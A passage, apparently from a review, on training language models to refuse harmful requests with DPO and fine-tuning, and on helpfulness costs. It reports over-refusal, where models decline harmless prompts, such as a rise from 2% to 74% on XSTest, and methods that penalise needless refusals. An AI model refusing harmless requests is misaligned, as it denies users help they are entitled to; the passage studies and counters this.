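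Their training log shows how this can happen. The implicit reward of the chosen refusals rose by 0.85 at $\beta=0.1$, which means they became about 5,000 times as likely. A type of answer that started with a one-in-a-million chance would still appear only 0.5% of the time. The developers eventually taught the model to refuse by supervised fine-tuning, which raised its refusal rate on 218 held-out requests to 97.2%. The model is small and the DPO test was tiny, but one would expect DPO to fail this way when the model almost never produces good responses to begin with.

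### Does helpfulness suffer?

*More is Less* reports that the data source had little effect on general ability. For any one model, average scores on five benchmarks differed by at most two points between datasets. These models had trained on UltraFeedback pairs instead of the safety pairs, so the scores don't show that safety training left helpfulness intact. Some individual benchmark scores also changed more than the averages. One Mistral model scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU after training on pairs that combined a GPT-4o response with one of its own, compared with 47% after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but a gain on TruthfulQA offset most of the loss.

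Over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, is a more direct problem, and using a model's own responses doesn't prevent it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own refusals. Unsafe answers fell from 26% to 0.1%, but refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, rose from 2% to 74%. The method was self-distillation on politically harmful requests, so DPO might behave differently.

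DPO reduced over-refusal in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa. After supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the models still refused every harmful test prompt, and the share of harmless prompts they refused fell to 11%. But the refusals became less fluent. After fine-tuning alone, 32% to 45% of refusals were of medium or high quality, and DPO returned quality to about the level of the untuned model. The paper attributes this to the DPO loss, which compares refusals with compliant answers and so does not reward refusing in good Hausa.

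Developers can also include harmless prompts in the preference data, with a helpful answer as the chosen response and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes such pairs in a dataset for training reward models. Five open models write the responses to both harmful and harmless prompts, and a template makes them refuse the harmless ones. Refusals are chosen for some prompts and rejected for others, so a model can't fit the labels by learning to refuse everything. *EOPSA* (2026) applies the same idea to training on a model's own responses. A copy of the model acts as the teacher, with a hidden instruction to refuse harmful prompts and another to answer harmless ones fully and without safety warnings.
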